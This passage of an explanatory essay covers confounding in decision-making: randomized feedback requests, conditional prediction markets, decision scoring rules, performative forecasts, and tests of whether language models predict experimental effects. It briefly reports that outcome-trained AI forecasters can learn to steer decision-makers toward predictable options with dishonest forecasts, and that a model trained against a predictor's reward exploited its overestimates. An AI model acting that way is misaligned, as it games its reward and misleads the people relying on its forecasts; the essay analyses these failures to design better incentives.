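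Randomized requests can correct for this. Suppose the developer asks 1,000 randomly chosen users of the old model for a rating, and 600 reply, of whom 450 are satisfied. The satisfaction rate among all 1,000 could be from 45% to 85%, depending on the 400 who didn't reply. The developer then picks 80 of those 400 at random and pays them to answer. If all 80 reply and 50 are satisfied, each reply represents five of the 400, and the estimate is (450 + 5 × 50)/1,000, or 70%. If some of the 80 still refuse, the result is a range, but a narrower one than before.

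The developer can request feedback more often where volunteered feedback is most misleading, as long as it records the probability of each request and weights the answers accordingly. Refusals are one such case, because users often complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues used a language model to find 572 such complaints in a dataset of about 186,000 examples and correct their labels. The correction raised the share of test cases in which their smaller reward model preferred a proper refusal from 29% to 90%. But the model's accuracy on harmless requests, which the chatbot should answer, fell from 97% to 72%.

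Randomized requests for feedback would add the views of users who accepted a refusal without complaint, but users who wanted the dangerous answer would still dislike the refusal. Requests can also annoy people or make them more critical. To measure this, the developer can compare how often users return in the groups that did and didn't get a request.

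## Do forecasts conditional on a decision show what the decision would cause?

A decision-maker who distrusts past records can instead ask people to forecast what will happen under each option. Economists have proposed markets for this purpose, but the usual way of rewarding forecasts reintroduces confounding.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents serves as a forecast of about a 40% probability. In a conditional market, the organizer cancels all trades and refunds the money unless a specified decision is made. A company's board could open one market on the company's future share price if it fires the chief executive and another on the price if it keeps him, then compare the two forecasts.

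In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed using such markets to advise decisions, and he soon named the government version futarchy, as he recounts in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. Under futarchy, citizens decide democratically what they want, such as higher national welfare by some agreed measure. Markets then forecast that measure under each policy, and the government adopts the policy with the better forecast.

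### What cancelled bets reward

Suppose a trader pays q for a contract that pays $1 if an outcome Y occurs, and gets the money back if decision A doesn't happen. The trader's expected profit is

P(A) · (P(Y | A) − q).

This is zero when q = P(Y | A), so trading pushes the price towards the observational prediction. No one's profit depends on what the decision would have caused in the cancelled cases.

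For example, suppose times are equally likely to be good or bad, and traders have to bet before they know which. The government will know when it decides whether to adopt a policy, and it will adopt it in 90% of bad times and 10% of good ones. The policy always raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points.

| | With the policy | Without the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success in good times | 85% | 80% |
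| Chance of success in bad times | 35% | 30% |
| Share of these decisions that fall in bad times | 90% | 10% |
| Forecast if the government decides | 40% | 75% |
| Forecast if a coin decides | 60% | 55% |

The conditional forecasts are accurate, since 40% of adopted policies succeed. But a government that compared 40% with 75% would reject a policy that helps in both good and bad times. The state of the times plays the same role as the severity of the illness in the hospital example. If bets count only when the government decided by coin flip, both columns contain the same mix of good and bad times, and the forecasts differ by the policy's true effect.

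*Prediction market does not imply causation*, by the blogger Dynomight, discusses a real 2022 market that used points instead of money. Its prices implied an 18% chance of a nuclear launch that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and 5.4% if it didn't. The obvious explanation is that NATO and Russian planes might clash. Another is that a declaration would reveal that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought and might take other dangerous steps. Dynomight thinks the obvious explanation is probably right, but the prices would look the same in either case.

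This can happen even when the traders agree and share all their information. Anders_H (2015), in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, imagines a world with seven equally likely states. The United States suffers a nuclear attack in two of them, whoever is president. Hillary Clinton wins the 2016 election in three states, one of which has an attack, and Jeb Bush wins in the other four, one of which has an attack. Traders who know all this will price an attack at 1/3 if Clinton wins and 1/4 if Bush wins. If someone could install either candidate regardless of the state, the chance would be 2/7 with either one. The confounder is whether North Korea's leader stays in power, which affects both the election and the risk of an attack.

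An organizer can rule out reverse causation by fixing the order of events, for example by asking what the share price will be in two years if the board fires the chief executive this month. But confounders remain. In Dynomight's example, a billionaire has just bought the company, and people say he hates the chief executive and wants to ruin the company out of spite. Firing a bad chief executive would then suggest that the rumours are true, so traders would expect the share price to fall.

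### Is the flaw fundamental?

Dynomight later called this flaw "fundamental", while Hanson calls it "minor", but they agree on much of the argument.

| Premise | Dynomight | Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled bets reward the observational prediction | Agrees | Agrees |
| The observational prediction can differ from the effect of the decision | Agrees | Agrees |
| The difference can persist when prices determine the decision | Agrees | Agrees only if new information arrives between the price and the decision |
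| Organizers can avoid the problem in practice | Only at a cost | Usually, with clear timing and insiders who trade |

Hanson listed this problem as "decision selection bias" in the slides for a 2002 talk, *Conditional Markets*. In a later post, *Decision Selection Bias*, he argues that it arises only when the decision uses information that the prices don't reflect. The policy example supports him, because its prices mislead only when the government knows more than the traders. If the traders know that times are bad when they bet, the prices are 35% with the policy and 30% without it. If neither the traders nor the government knows whether times are bad, the prices are 60% and 55%. Both pairs give the correct effect of 5 percentage points.

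Anders_H suggested that a government could solve this problem by committing in advance to follow the prices on a fixed date, and believed that this would work in theory.

In Dynomight's counterexample, traders bet on whether each of two coins will land heads. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. When trading ends, the organizer flips the coin with the higher price and cancels the bets on the other. Coin A is the better choice, but suppose the organizer will reveal which kind coin B is a day before trading ends. If it always lands heads, its price will rise, the organizer will flip it and its buyers will win. If it always lands tails, its price will fall and its buyers will get their money back. Coin B's buyers can hardly lose, so before the announcement a contract that pays $1 if coin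 B lands heads is worth almost $1. This would be true even if coin B had only a 10% chance of always landing heads.

Bolton Bailey set up this market on the prediction site Manifold, using the site's play money. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that traders bid coin B up to about 90%. Another user added more markets to try to correct the prices, but the gap remained.

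In this version the closing prices are still a good guide, because by then everyone knows which coin is better. Dynomight therefore proposed a second version, in which each day there is a 1-in-30 chance that the organizer ends the market immediately and a 1-in-30 chance that the truth about coin B is announced, so either is equally likely to happen first. Of every 200 such markets, 100 end before the announcement. Coin B is flipped in all of these and lands heads in 59. In the other 100 the announcement comes first, and coin B lands heads in 59 while bets on it are cancelled in 41. Bets on coin B therefore count in 159 markets and win in 118, so a contract on it is worth 74 cents, compared with 60 cents for coin A. Even if coin B had only a 45% chance of being the good coin, its price would be 62 cents. An organizer who ended the market before the announcement would then flip coin B, with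 a 45% chance of heads, instead of coin A, with a 60% chance.

Hanson accepts these calculations and agrees that following such prices naively would be a mistake. He replies that in both versions, information arrives after traders set a price but before anyone decides, and that this can be avoided. For the second version, he would open a new market just before each possible decision, with the options of flipping coin A, flipping coin B, or waiting. A bet on flipping coin B now would be worth 59 cents, because nobody could learn anything more before the flip.

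Hanson's more general remedies follow from the same idea. People who know what the decision-maker knows should be free to trade, or the decision-maker should publish that information. The organizer should announce when the decision will be made shortly beforehand, so that traders needn't worry about what might come out later. He also suggests paying more for information just before the measured period, so that traders reveal it in time.

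These remedies are reasonable for a board that votes openly on a fixed date, but they would not help with the spiteful billionaire, who has every reason to keep his plans secret. Clear timing is also difficult in an emergency. A subtler problem is that traders' knowledge reaches the price gradually. Dynomight imagines a blogger who reads appeals from banned commenters only if a market gives them more than a 25% chance of success. The price of one appeal is 30%, and a trader believes it should be 20%. If she is right, others will probably reach the same conclusion and the price will fall below 25%, so the blogger won't read the appeal and her bet won't count. If she is wrong, the bet will count and she will lose. She therefore has little reason to bet, and the price stays too high.

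Changing the payouts can't solve this as long as some bets are cancelled. Suppose two traders agree about what will happen when bets count but disagree about the cases where bets are cancelled. They will be willing to pay the same price whatever the payouts are, so the price can't reflect their different views of the decision's effect.

It is unclear how often the bias would be large enough to change a decision. Hanson thinks this would be rare, but he bases that on diagrams of hypothetical companies, not on data about real decisions. He says he hopes to run laboratory experiments. According to the Manifold article, the coin example is artificial because traders know the exact odds and know that a revelation is coming. In the article's second experiment, traders chose moves in rock-paper-scissors against another user and won a best-of-seven match by 4 to 3. The article doesn't present this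 as a meaningful test, and a player who chose at random would win half of such matches.

Dynomight's criticism clearly applies to ordinary conditional markets such as the one on the no-fly zone, where the decision-makers didn't trade or announce when they would decide. Hanson's version could do better, but nobody has yet shown that it does for decisions that matter.

### Letting chance decide which bets count

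Both sides accept randomization as the remedy. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. On a roll of 1 to 19, the organizer refunds all the bets and the decision-maker chooses freely, using the prices as a guide. On a roll of 20, the bets count and a coin flip determines the decision. In the policy example, the prices would then be 60% and 55%.

The coin flip determines only 5% of decisions, and half of those are wrong. A wrong choice loses 5 points, so the average loss is 0.125 points per decision. A city might accept this for a parking rule, but Dynomight hopes NATO would never accept it for a no-fly zone.

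Hanson points out that occasionally rejecting a good change does less harm than adopting a bad one, and proposes rejecting a random 5% of the changes that would otherwise go ahead. A reader objected that this helps only if the random rejections have a separate market, as the example shows. Out of 1,000 decisions, the government would adopt the policy in 500, and chance would block 25 of those. If one market covers all rejections, the forecast without the policy falls only from 75% to 73%. A separate market for the 25 random rejections gives a forecast of 35%, which is 5 points below the 40% for the adopted policies, and that difference is the correct effect.

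Rare payouts also discourage traders. Suppose a trader sees a contract at 55 cents that should cost 60. With the 20-sided die and the coin, the bet counts 2.5% of the time, so the expected profit is about an eighth of a cent, a return of 0.2%. The Manifold article notes that nobody will correct a price for that return if a savings account pays 4%. Rare payouts make manipulation cheaper too, because a contractor who bids up its own proposal will usually get the money back. The organizer could make trading more attractive by running 20 markets, announcing that only one will count, and letting traders use the same money in all of them.

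This suits research funding particularly well. Dynomight proposes opening markets on the results of 100 possible randomized trials, running five of them chosen at random, and using the forecasts to choose ten more from the rest. *0.836 Bits of Evidence In Favor of Futarchy* describes a very small version, with markets on the results of randomized self-experiments. The organizer then ran two of the experiments.

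When nobody would agree to randomize, a natural experiment may be available. Hanson suggests election markets in which bets count only if the vote is almost tied, much like comparing cases on either side of a cutoff. But a close vote can itself affect what happens next. Dynomight gives the example of a candidate who would dispute a narrow defeat and cause riots, which would make the winner look more dangerous than a clear win would.

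Markets can also adjust for known confounders. With separate markets for good and bad times, the prices in the policy example would be 85% and 80% in good times and 35% and 30% in bad times, and averaging across good and bad times would recover 60% and 55%. But each further yes-or-no confounder doubles the number of markets, so ten confounders would require 2,048 markets for a single policy. Experts may also disagree about what the confounders are, as Anders_H notes.

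### Paying forecasters for every option

A decision-maker can also ask a single expert for a forecast and pay the expert according to a scoring rule, a formula that compares the forecast with the outcome. A rule is proper if honest forecasts earn the best expected score. The Brier score is proper for events that the forecast doesn't influence, such as tomorrow's weather, but it can reward dishonesty when the forecast affects a decision.

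Suppose an expert believes that option A has a 60% chance of success and option B has a 10% chance. The decision-maker will take the option with the higher forecast and score only the forecast for that option. If the expert is honest, the decision-maker takes option A, and the expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the expert instead forecasts 5% for option A, the decision-maker takes option B, and the expected penalty is only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The expert does better by lying because option B's likely failure is easier to predict than option A's outcome.

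Decision scoring rules prevent this by giving every option a some chance p(a) of selection, and dividing the score by that chance. The expected penalty is then

Σ p(a) · (penalty for a) / p(a) = Σ (penalty for a),

summed over all the options. The selection probabilities cancel, so the expert can't gain by changing them. If the decision-maker takes the preferred option 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time, honesty has an expected penalty of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. Saying 5% for option A raises it to 0.63. This is the same inverse-propensity weighting that researchers use on logged decisions, and Chen and colleagues applied it to forecasts in 2011.

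Dynomight describes a similar bet for the banned commenters. If the price ends below 25%, there is a one-in-ten chance that the blogger reads the appeal, and the stakes are ten times larger if so. The larger stakes offset the lower chance, so traders have the same incentive as if the blogger read every appeal.

The decision-maker still has to take the worse option sometimes. In the example, this reduces the success rate by 5% of 50 points, or 2.5 points. Lowering the chance to 1% would shrink the reduction to half a point, but the payment for the rare option would be 100 times the usual amount instead of 20 times. Few experts could afford the possible loss, and one unlucky outcome could outweigh years of good forecasts.

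### Forecasts that change what they predict

Researchers call a forecast performative if it influences its own outcome. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, define such a forecast F as correct if

F = P(Y | do(F)),

which means that the forecast still matches the outcome after people have reacted to it. Sometimes no forecast can do this. In their example, a government introduces social distancing if the forecast probability of many covid-19 cases is above 50%, and distancing always prevents the outbreak. A high forecast then leads to few cases and a low one leads to many, so every forecast is wrong.

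A conditional forecast avoids the contradiction. The forecaster predicts many cases without distancing and few with it, and both predictions stay true whatever the government does. Boeken and colleagues prove that a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the forecast carries no further information about the outcome once the action is known. This condition fails if the forecast frightens people into staying at home whatever the government decides.

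It also fails if the action is confounded. In the policy example, suppose the government reads the forecasts of 40% and 75% and in response adopts the policy in only half of bad times and never in good ones. The success rates become 35% with the policy and 63% without it, so publishing the forecasts has made both wrong. The interventional predictions, 60% and 55%, stay correct however the government responds.

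Even when a correct conditional forecast exists, Boeken and colleagues prove that the usual scoring rules don't generally reward it. One of their two solutions is to reward the forecaster partly for how well the decision-maker fares and partly by an ordinary scoring rule on a suitable scale. The expert in the earlier example would then lose by steering the decision towards failure. This also addresses the harmful self-fulfilling forecasts that van Amsterdam and colleagues described in hospitals, because a forecaster whose reward depends on patients' recovery has no reason to prefer them.

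The other solution is to score only the forecaster's error, (q − p)², where p is the true probability and q is the forecast. The Brier score also penalizes the randomness of the outcome, which a forecaster can reduce by steering towards predictable outcomes. If the same forecast applies to two independent cases with outcomes y₁ and y₂ (each 1 or 0), the product (y₁ − q)(y₂ − q) averages exactly (q − p)². But a unique event, such as a war, has only one outcome. A forecast about an option nobody takes has no outcome to check it against, so checking the forecasts for every option still requires some randomization.

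### AI forecasters trained on resolved questions

Developers can train language models to forecast by giving them questions with known answers and rewarding accuracy. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) covers only predictions that researchers can score against what happened. It lists feedback between forecasts and outcomes as a problem for future work.

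A question such as "If the government adopts the policy, will it succeed?" has an answer only if the government adopts the policy. A model trained on such questions will learn to forecast 40% with the policy and 75% without it, because those forecasts have an average Brier score of about 0.21. The interventional predictions have a worse score, about 0.25, so training would penalize a model for giving them.

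Giving a model the news may reduce the bias, because the news may show whether times are good or bad. But decision-makers often know things that never appear in the news, and some combinations of conditions and decisions are rare. In the example, only 5 of every 100 questions would show what happens in bad times without the policy. If people also act on a model's forecasts, training on the outcomes could lead it to make forecasts that steer them towards predictable options, as with the expert who understated option A. To avoid both problems, a developer could train and test the model on decisions made largely by chance, such as lotteries and very close votes.

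Tao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *PROPHET*, use the do-notation with a language model, although for a different purpose. They wanted a set of forecasting questions that a system could answer from news articles. For each article, they estimate how much the event it reports changed the chance of the actual answer y*:

P(Y = y* | do(X = 1)) − P(Y = y* | do(X = 0)),

where X is 1 if the reported event happened and 0 if it didn't.

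To calculate this, they assume that later events can't cause earlier ones and that one event directly affects another only within 30 days. They then adjust for the events of the previous 30 days with the formula that corrected for severity in the hospital example, but a language model estimates the probabilities instead of taking them from records. With 20 earlier events the formula would have more than a million terms, so a language model first condenses the articles into a few groups. A question entered the main set if at least one article scored above 0.7. Of the questions from the betting site Polymarket that resolved in January 2025, 612 passed and 43 did not.

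When a model received the 20 highest-scoring articles for each question, its Brier score improved by 0.084 on the main set and by 0.018 on the rest. Tao and colleagues take this as evidence that their measure works, but these articles would help a forecaster even if the estimated effects were wrong, because the measure uses the actual answer to select articles that a language model believes point towards it. The formula also requires every common cause to appear in the news, and the researchers didn't compare any of their estimates with a randomized result.

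### Policy forecasts on Weibo

A test from November 2026 comes closer to asking models about effects. In *No Note Is an Island*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) studied a feature of the Chinese social network Weibo that lets users attach corrections to misleading posts. They identified five changes to the feature's rules between 2023 and 2025, such as a payment of 5 to 50 yuan for certain approved corrections. Models read the text of each change and earlier data, then predicted whether each of four measures of activity would rise, fall or stay about the same. They made separate predictions for days 1 to 14 and days 29 to 90, for a total of 40 questions.

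The researchers determined the right answers by estimating what would have happened without each change. They fitted a regression that included the trend and the day of the week to the earlier data, then projected it forward. The answer was "rise" if actual activity was more than 20% above the projection and "fall" if it was more than 20% below.

| Forecaster | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 66.7% |
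| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 51.7% |
| Average of 12 people | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.6 | 39.2% |

GPT-6 Astra beat the human average by about seven of the 40 questions. If the questions were independent, its score would have a standard error of about 7 points, but the uncertainty is larger because each policy accounts for eight questions. The models did much worse at predicting daily activity. Fan and colleagues used them to set up simulations of the platform, and the results had correlations of only −0.10 to 0.16 with the actual daily figures.

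The answers are also uncertain. The projection has no comparison group, so the estimated effect of the new rule includes the effects of anything else that changed, such as a major news story or another part of Weibo. Such changes are especially likely over 90 days. One of the five changes studied was an update to the published rules, and the researchers couldn't verify when the rules themselves took effect. A model that predicts the platform's general direction well could therefore score highly without being able to predict the rules' effects.

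Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't establish causal effects. If Weibo had offered the payments to a random half of its contributors, researchers could have scored the models' forecasts against a measured effect.

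## Can language models predict the results of experiments?

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a large collection of text. Most of that text is observational, but some reports randomized experiments, so a model may also have learned something about the effects of actions. Researchers can test this by describing an experiment to a model, asking it to predict the result, and comparing the prediction with the actual result.

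### Actions as interventions

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Shaking the Foundations* that a model trained to continue records can go wrong when it starts choosing actions itself. In the records, an action is evidence of what the person who chose it knew. A model that simply continues the text will wrongly treat its own actions as the same kind of evidence.

Suppose a model learns from the hospital's records in the earlier example, which don't mention severity. Half the patients are severe, but 80% of the treated ones are, because doctors could see who was severely ill. If the model decides to treat a new patient, the chance that this patient is severe is still 50%, and the right forecast is a 70% chance of recovery. A model that interprets its own choice as a doctor's will raise its estimate of the chance of severe illness to 80% and forecast a 58% chance of recovery.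 If it then has to make a second such decision, it will choose treatment 68% of the time instead of 50%. Choosing treatment again will raise its estimate of the chance of severe illness to 94%, although it has received no new information about the patient. Ortega and colleagues call such errors delusions.

If θ is the hidden cause, here severity, the two ways of updating are

P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) · P(θ) for an action in the records, and

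P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) for the model's own action.

The model should still learn from what happens next, because the patient's response to the treatment is evidence about severity. Ordinary training on records teaches only the first rule. Ortega and colleagues show that a model can learn the second if it acts during training while an expert supplies the action they would have taken at each step.

A similar error can affect experiments on simulated people. Suppose a researcher asks a model to play a shopper and compares a price of $3 with one of $8. In ordinary text, a higher price suggests a more expensive shop with richer customers, so changing the price may also change the kind of shopper the model simulates. That would confound the experiment even though the researcher set the prices. Telling the model that the price was chosen at random might help, but *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based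 A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) cites work suggesting that revealing the design can itself change how simulated participants respond.

### Predicting effects across many experiments

The best-known evidence that models can predict effects comes from a 2026 *Nature* study led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar. It covers 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. The researchers showed GPT-4, a model from 2023, the material from each condition and asked it to answer as a representative sample of Americans would. They then compared the simulated answers between conditions, as they would with real participants.

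The predicted effects correlated strongly with the measured ones and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 in an earlier version with 476 effects, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. But the predicted effects were systematically too large. The correlations were lower in a second collection, which had 606 effects from 15 megastudies (large trials that test many interventions at once). Pooled expert forecasts did about as well as the model on these effects.

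Survey experiments mostly measure what people say after reading something. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) instead tested a GPT model on 1,261 conclusions from 276 field experiments in leading economics journals, on subjects such as job discrimination and incentives in schools. For each conclusion, the model had to choose between the true version, its reverse and a statement that there was no relationship. It was right 78% of the time. Random guessing would give 33%, but a fairer baseline is probably about 50%, because published conclusions usually report some effect and a model could always rule out "no relationship". The test also did not cover the size of effects. When the researchers repeated each question, the model was right almost every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong almost every time on 18%, so its errors were consistent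 rather than random. It did worst on subjects such as ethnicity and social norms.

### Two vaccination trials

A researcher planning a trial needs to predict the effect of one intervention in one population. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) tested models on two completed trials of ways to encourage covid-19 vaccination. In Sweden, 8,286 adults were in a control group or one of five treatment groups, one of which was offered 200 kronor (about $24) to get vaccinated. In rural Ghana, whole villages saw a video with a placebo message, a health message, or an offer of about $3 or $10. Official records showed who got vaccinated.

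The researchers split each trial's participants into a 20% pilot, 20% for a separate analysis, and a held-out 60% to test the predictions. They used four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, some with additional training on the pilot, on 87,680 records from related experiments and surveys, or on both. All four are well behind the current frontier. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error in the predicted effects, in percentage points.

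| Forecast | Sweden | Ghana |
|---|---|---|
| No effect in any group | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| The pilot's own estimates | 1.7 | 11.9 |
| Models without extra training | 2.3 to 24.7 | 2.0 to 44.5 |
| Models trained on related studies | 8.0 to 19.1 | 1.1 to 22.1 |
| Models trained on the pilot | 2.3 to 3.0 | 6.1 to 13.3 |
| Models trained on related studies, then the pilot | 1.3 to 3.3 | 3.8 to 8.3 |

Without the pilot, the models were sometimes wrong about a group's vaccination rate by as much as 75 points. After they were trained on the pilot, more than 80% of their predicted rates were as close to the actual rates as chance variation would allow. A researcher who checked only the rates would have concluded that the simulated participants were realistic.

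But their predicted effects mostly followed the pilot. In Sweden, the payment raised vaccination by 4.7 points among the held-out participants, but by only 1.6 points in the pilot's raw data. The models trained on the pilot alone predicted 1.6 to 2.8 points. In Ghana, the $10 offer raised vaccination by 11.2 points in the held-out villages, but the pilot had only ten or eleven villages per group, and by chance the offer appeared to lower vaccination by 6.9 points. The models associated the pilot's results with the names of its villages and predicted much smaller effects elsewhere. This made some of their forecasts more accurate than the pilot's estimates, but only because the pilot was so noisy that predicting no effect was also more accurate.

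These trials can't show that the models have no skill at predicting effects, because the measured effects are noisy. Even a forecaster who knew the true effects could have had an error of up to 3.5 points in Sweden and 14.3 in Ghana. The comparison with ordinary statistics is more informative. Batistoni and colleagues compared their trained models with logistic regressions fitted to the same data, on effects, rates and individual predictions. In 72 comparisons, the language model was more accurate once and less accurate 26 times, and the rest showed no clear difference. In Sweden, the models trained on the pilot could partly predict who would get vaccinated, but so could a regression on four questions about attitudes to vaccines. Prediction-powered inference improved precision by similar amounts with either method's predictions.

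Training on related studies did not teach the models how people respond to payments. The four models trained this way predicted that the Swedish payment would change vaccination by 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. But this was a poor test of whether past experiments can help, because the related studies included only two cash incentives with an observed change in behaviour. One raised vaccination by 1 point, and a labelling error made the other appear to lower it by 14.

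### How both findings can hold

The high correlations in the *Nature* study are compatible with the poor estimates in the vaccination trials because correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions. If a model always predicts twice the true effect, its correlation with the truth is 1, but its errors are as large as if it had predicted no effect. If it predicts three times the true effect, its errors are twice as large as that. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which models exaggerated effects by a factor of 2 to 10.

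A correlation also depends on how much the true effects differ. Suppose the effects in a large archive have a standard deviation of 10 points, and a model's forecasts have random errors of about 6 points. The correlation is then 10/√(10² + 6²), or 0.86. If the same model forecasts several treatments in one trial, whose effects average zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, the correlation falls to 0.32. Its typical error is still 6 points, three times the error from forecasting no effect. The five measured effects in Sweden had a standard deviation of about 2 points. Megastudies also compare interventions with the same aim, which often have similar effects. This may be why the correlations were lower in megastudies.

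A model with a high correlation across an archive can therefore be useful for choosing which of 100 very different ideas to test first, but it may be useless for deciding whether a $24 payment is worth the cost or how many participants a trial needs. The outcomes also differed. Most survey experiments measure attitudes, whereas the vaccination trials recorded whether people got vaccinated.

### Correcting the predictions with human data

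If a model's errors are regular, researchers could correct them using past experiments on people. Persson and colleagues, who work at Spotify, set out when this is valid. Let Y* be the model's prediction for a case with features X, and let Y be the human outcome. The researcher uses past data to learn the calibration function

μ(x, y*) = E[Y | X = x, Y* = y*],

which is the average human outcome among cases with a given prediction. The estimated effect of a new treatment is the average of μ(X, Y*) over simulated cases with the treatment, minus the average over simulated cases without it.

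This assumes, first, that the treatment gives no further information about the human outcome once the features and the model's prediction are known, and second, that the relationship between predictions and outcomes is the same in the new experiment as in the old ones. Past data can refute the first assumption for old treatments, but only human outcomes can show whether it holds for a new one. In one of the paper's simulations, a model calibrated on two old treatments estimated the effect of a new one as 0.58 instead of 0.72, because the new treatment worked partly in a way the model's predictions missed.

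Randomness in the model's answers also shrinks the corrected effect. If the model answers each question K times and the researcher averages the answers, a linear correction recovers the fraction

V / (V + σ²/K)

of the true effect, where σ² is the variance between answers to the same question and V is the variance of the average answers between cases with the same features. If the two variances are equal, one answer per case recovers half the effect and ten answers recover 91%.

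Persson and colleagues applied the method to headline tests from the news site Upworthy, which randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same article between 2013 and 2015. They used 417 tests in which one of two headlines was a question, and asked GPT-4o-mini ten times to predict each headline's click rate.

| Source of the estimate | Effect of a question on the click rate | Share of the model's error removed |
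|---|---|---|
| Actual visitors | −0.00116 | |
| Model, uncorrected | −0.00045 | 0% |
| Model with linear correction | −0.00056 | 15% |
| Model with gradient-boosted trees | −0.00072 | About 40% |
| Model with a random forest | −0.00079 | About 50% |

Phrasing a headline as a question lowered the click rate by 0.116 percentage points. The model predicted the right direction but only 39% of the effect. Persson and colleagues conclude that the two flexible corrections eliminate this underestimate, because the remaining differences are within sampling error. But the standard error of those differences is about 0.03 percentage points, so the test could easily miss an error of a third of the effect. The corrections also used the length of each headline, so some of the improvement may come from information about length in the human data rather than from the language model.

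The uncorrected model underestimated this effect, but GPT-4 overestimated effects in the survey experiments. So researchers can't correct every model by dividing its predictions by the same number.

Picking the winner of a single test may be harder still. In Dooskin (2026), *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, a company that sells website evaluations reports its own attempts to predict 330 A/B tests of web pages from screenshots. Always picking the new version would have been right about three quarters of the time, so the company measured agreement with the results on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.14 overall and 0.11 on the tests with statistically significant results, and the confidence interval for the 0.11 included zero. A larger model did no better.

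The model agreed with the declared winner more often when the test's result was not significant. Dooskin's explanation is that the agency that catalogued the tests relied on its ideas about good web design when the data were unclear, and that the model's training text contained the same ideas. Similarly, fifteen human experts agreed with one another fairly well but predicted the actual results no better than chance. High agreement between several models, or between models and experts, is therefore weak evidence that a forecast is right.

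### Training on the results of experiments

Kolluri and colleagues built a training set called SocSci210 from 210 survey experiments, with 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants. They trained two open models to predict each participant's answer from the person's demographic details, the experimental condition and the question. They scored the models by how far apart the predicted and actual distributions of answers were under each condition.

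On studies that were not in the training data, training reduced this distance by 26% for the better of the two models, making it 13% smaller than GPT-4o's. The abstract of the conference version by Kolluri and colleagues gives 36% instead of 26%. When the researchers trained on some conditions of a study and tested on its other conditions, the improvement was 71%.

These results show that the models learned to predict answers to new questions, but not that they learned to predict effects. As with the Brier score, a model that predicts no effect can do better on this measure than one that gets the effect right but gets the overall level of the answers wrong. The 71% improvement is especially hard to interpret, because a model that has learned how people answer a question under one condition can roughly predict how they will answer it under another.

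Models can also learn less about effects from SocSci210 than its number of responses suggests. The dataset contains 5,998 combinations of a condition and a question. If one condition in each study serves as the control, about 4,800 effects remain, and many come from the same study. Batistoni and colleagues suggest organizing training data around effects instead, so that each example pairs a description of the intervention, its dose and its setting with the measured change.

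Medicine has many more experiments with published results. *DeepImagine* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to predict whether one group in a drug trial would do significantly better than another. The model starts from the result of a similar past trial and predicts how it would change if the trial had the new trial's number of participants, then its drug, and finally its measure of success. It repeats this from several past trials and averages the predictions before comparing the two groups.

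To train the step that changes the drug, the researchers used 57,000 pairs of results from different groups in the same trial. Participants were randomly assigned to these groups, so the difference between the results estimates an effect. Another 82,000 pairs came from different outcome measures for the same group. For the step that changes the number of participants, GPT-5 generated the results, because no trial shows what would have happened with a different number.

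Zheng and colleagues report that having a model work in steps predicted outcomes better than asking it for the answer at once, and that training the steps separately did better than training a model to predict the outcome directly. This is evidence that comparisons within trials are useful training data. But the model is finally asked only whether a difference is statistically significant, which depends on the size of the trial as well as the effect. The method also has to apply results from one trial to another with different patients, and randomization within each trial does not make the trials comparable. Zheng and colleagues describe the steps as approximations, not identified causal effects.

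### Experiments on AI models

It is easier to learn to predict an effect when researchers can come close to observing both potential outcomes. In AI research, they can train a model with a standard recipe, then train it again with one change. The difference between the results is the effect of the change, apart from random variation between runs. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 such results from nine research projects, which took about 172,000 hours on H100 chips. They put past results in Claude Opus 5's prompt, without training it further, and asked it to predict the effects of other changes.

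| Past results in the prompt | Rank correlation without them | Rank correlation with them |
|---|---|---|
| From the same project (five projects tested) | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Only from other projects (five projects tested) | 0.63 | 0.73 |

When the model was given past results from the same project, its average error in estimating the size of effects fell by 30% to 90%, and it did better than two standard statistical methods given the same data. Results from other projects improved its ranking of the effects but reduced the average error by only 7%. Past results also mattered more than the choice of model. In one project, the weakest of 13 models ranked the changes better with past results than the strongest did without them.

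Results from past projects don't always carry over to new ones. In one example, a change to a training algorithm called Muon had usually helped in other projects, so a method that copied the results of similar changes predicted an improvement. But the new project already used Muon, and the change made its model worse. Claude Opus 5 predicted the decline almost exactly, even without any past results.

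A predictor can also become unreliable when another model is trained to get high predictions from it. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose improvements to other models, using predicted effects as the reward. They estimated that testing every proposal would have cost more than $16 million. When the predictor had only a fixed set of past results to draw on, its rankings eventually became worse than random, because training favoured proposals whose effects the predictor overestimated.

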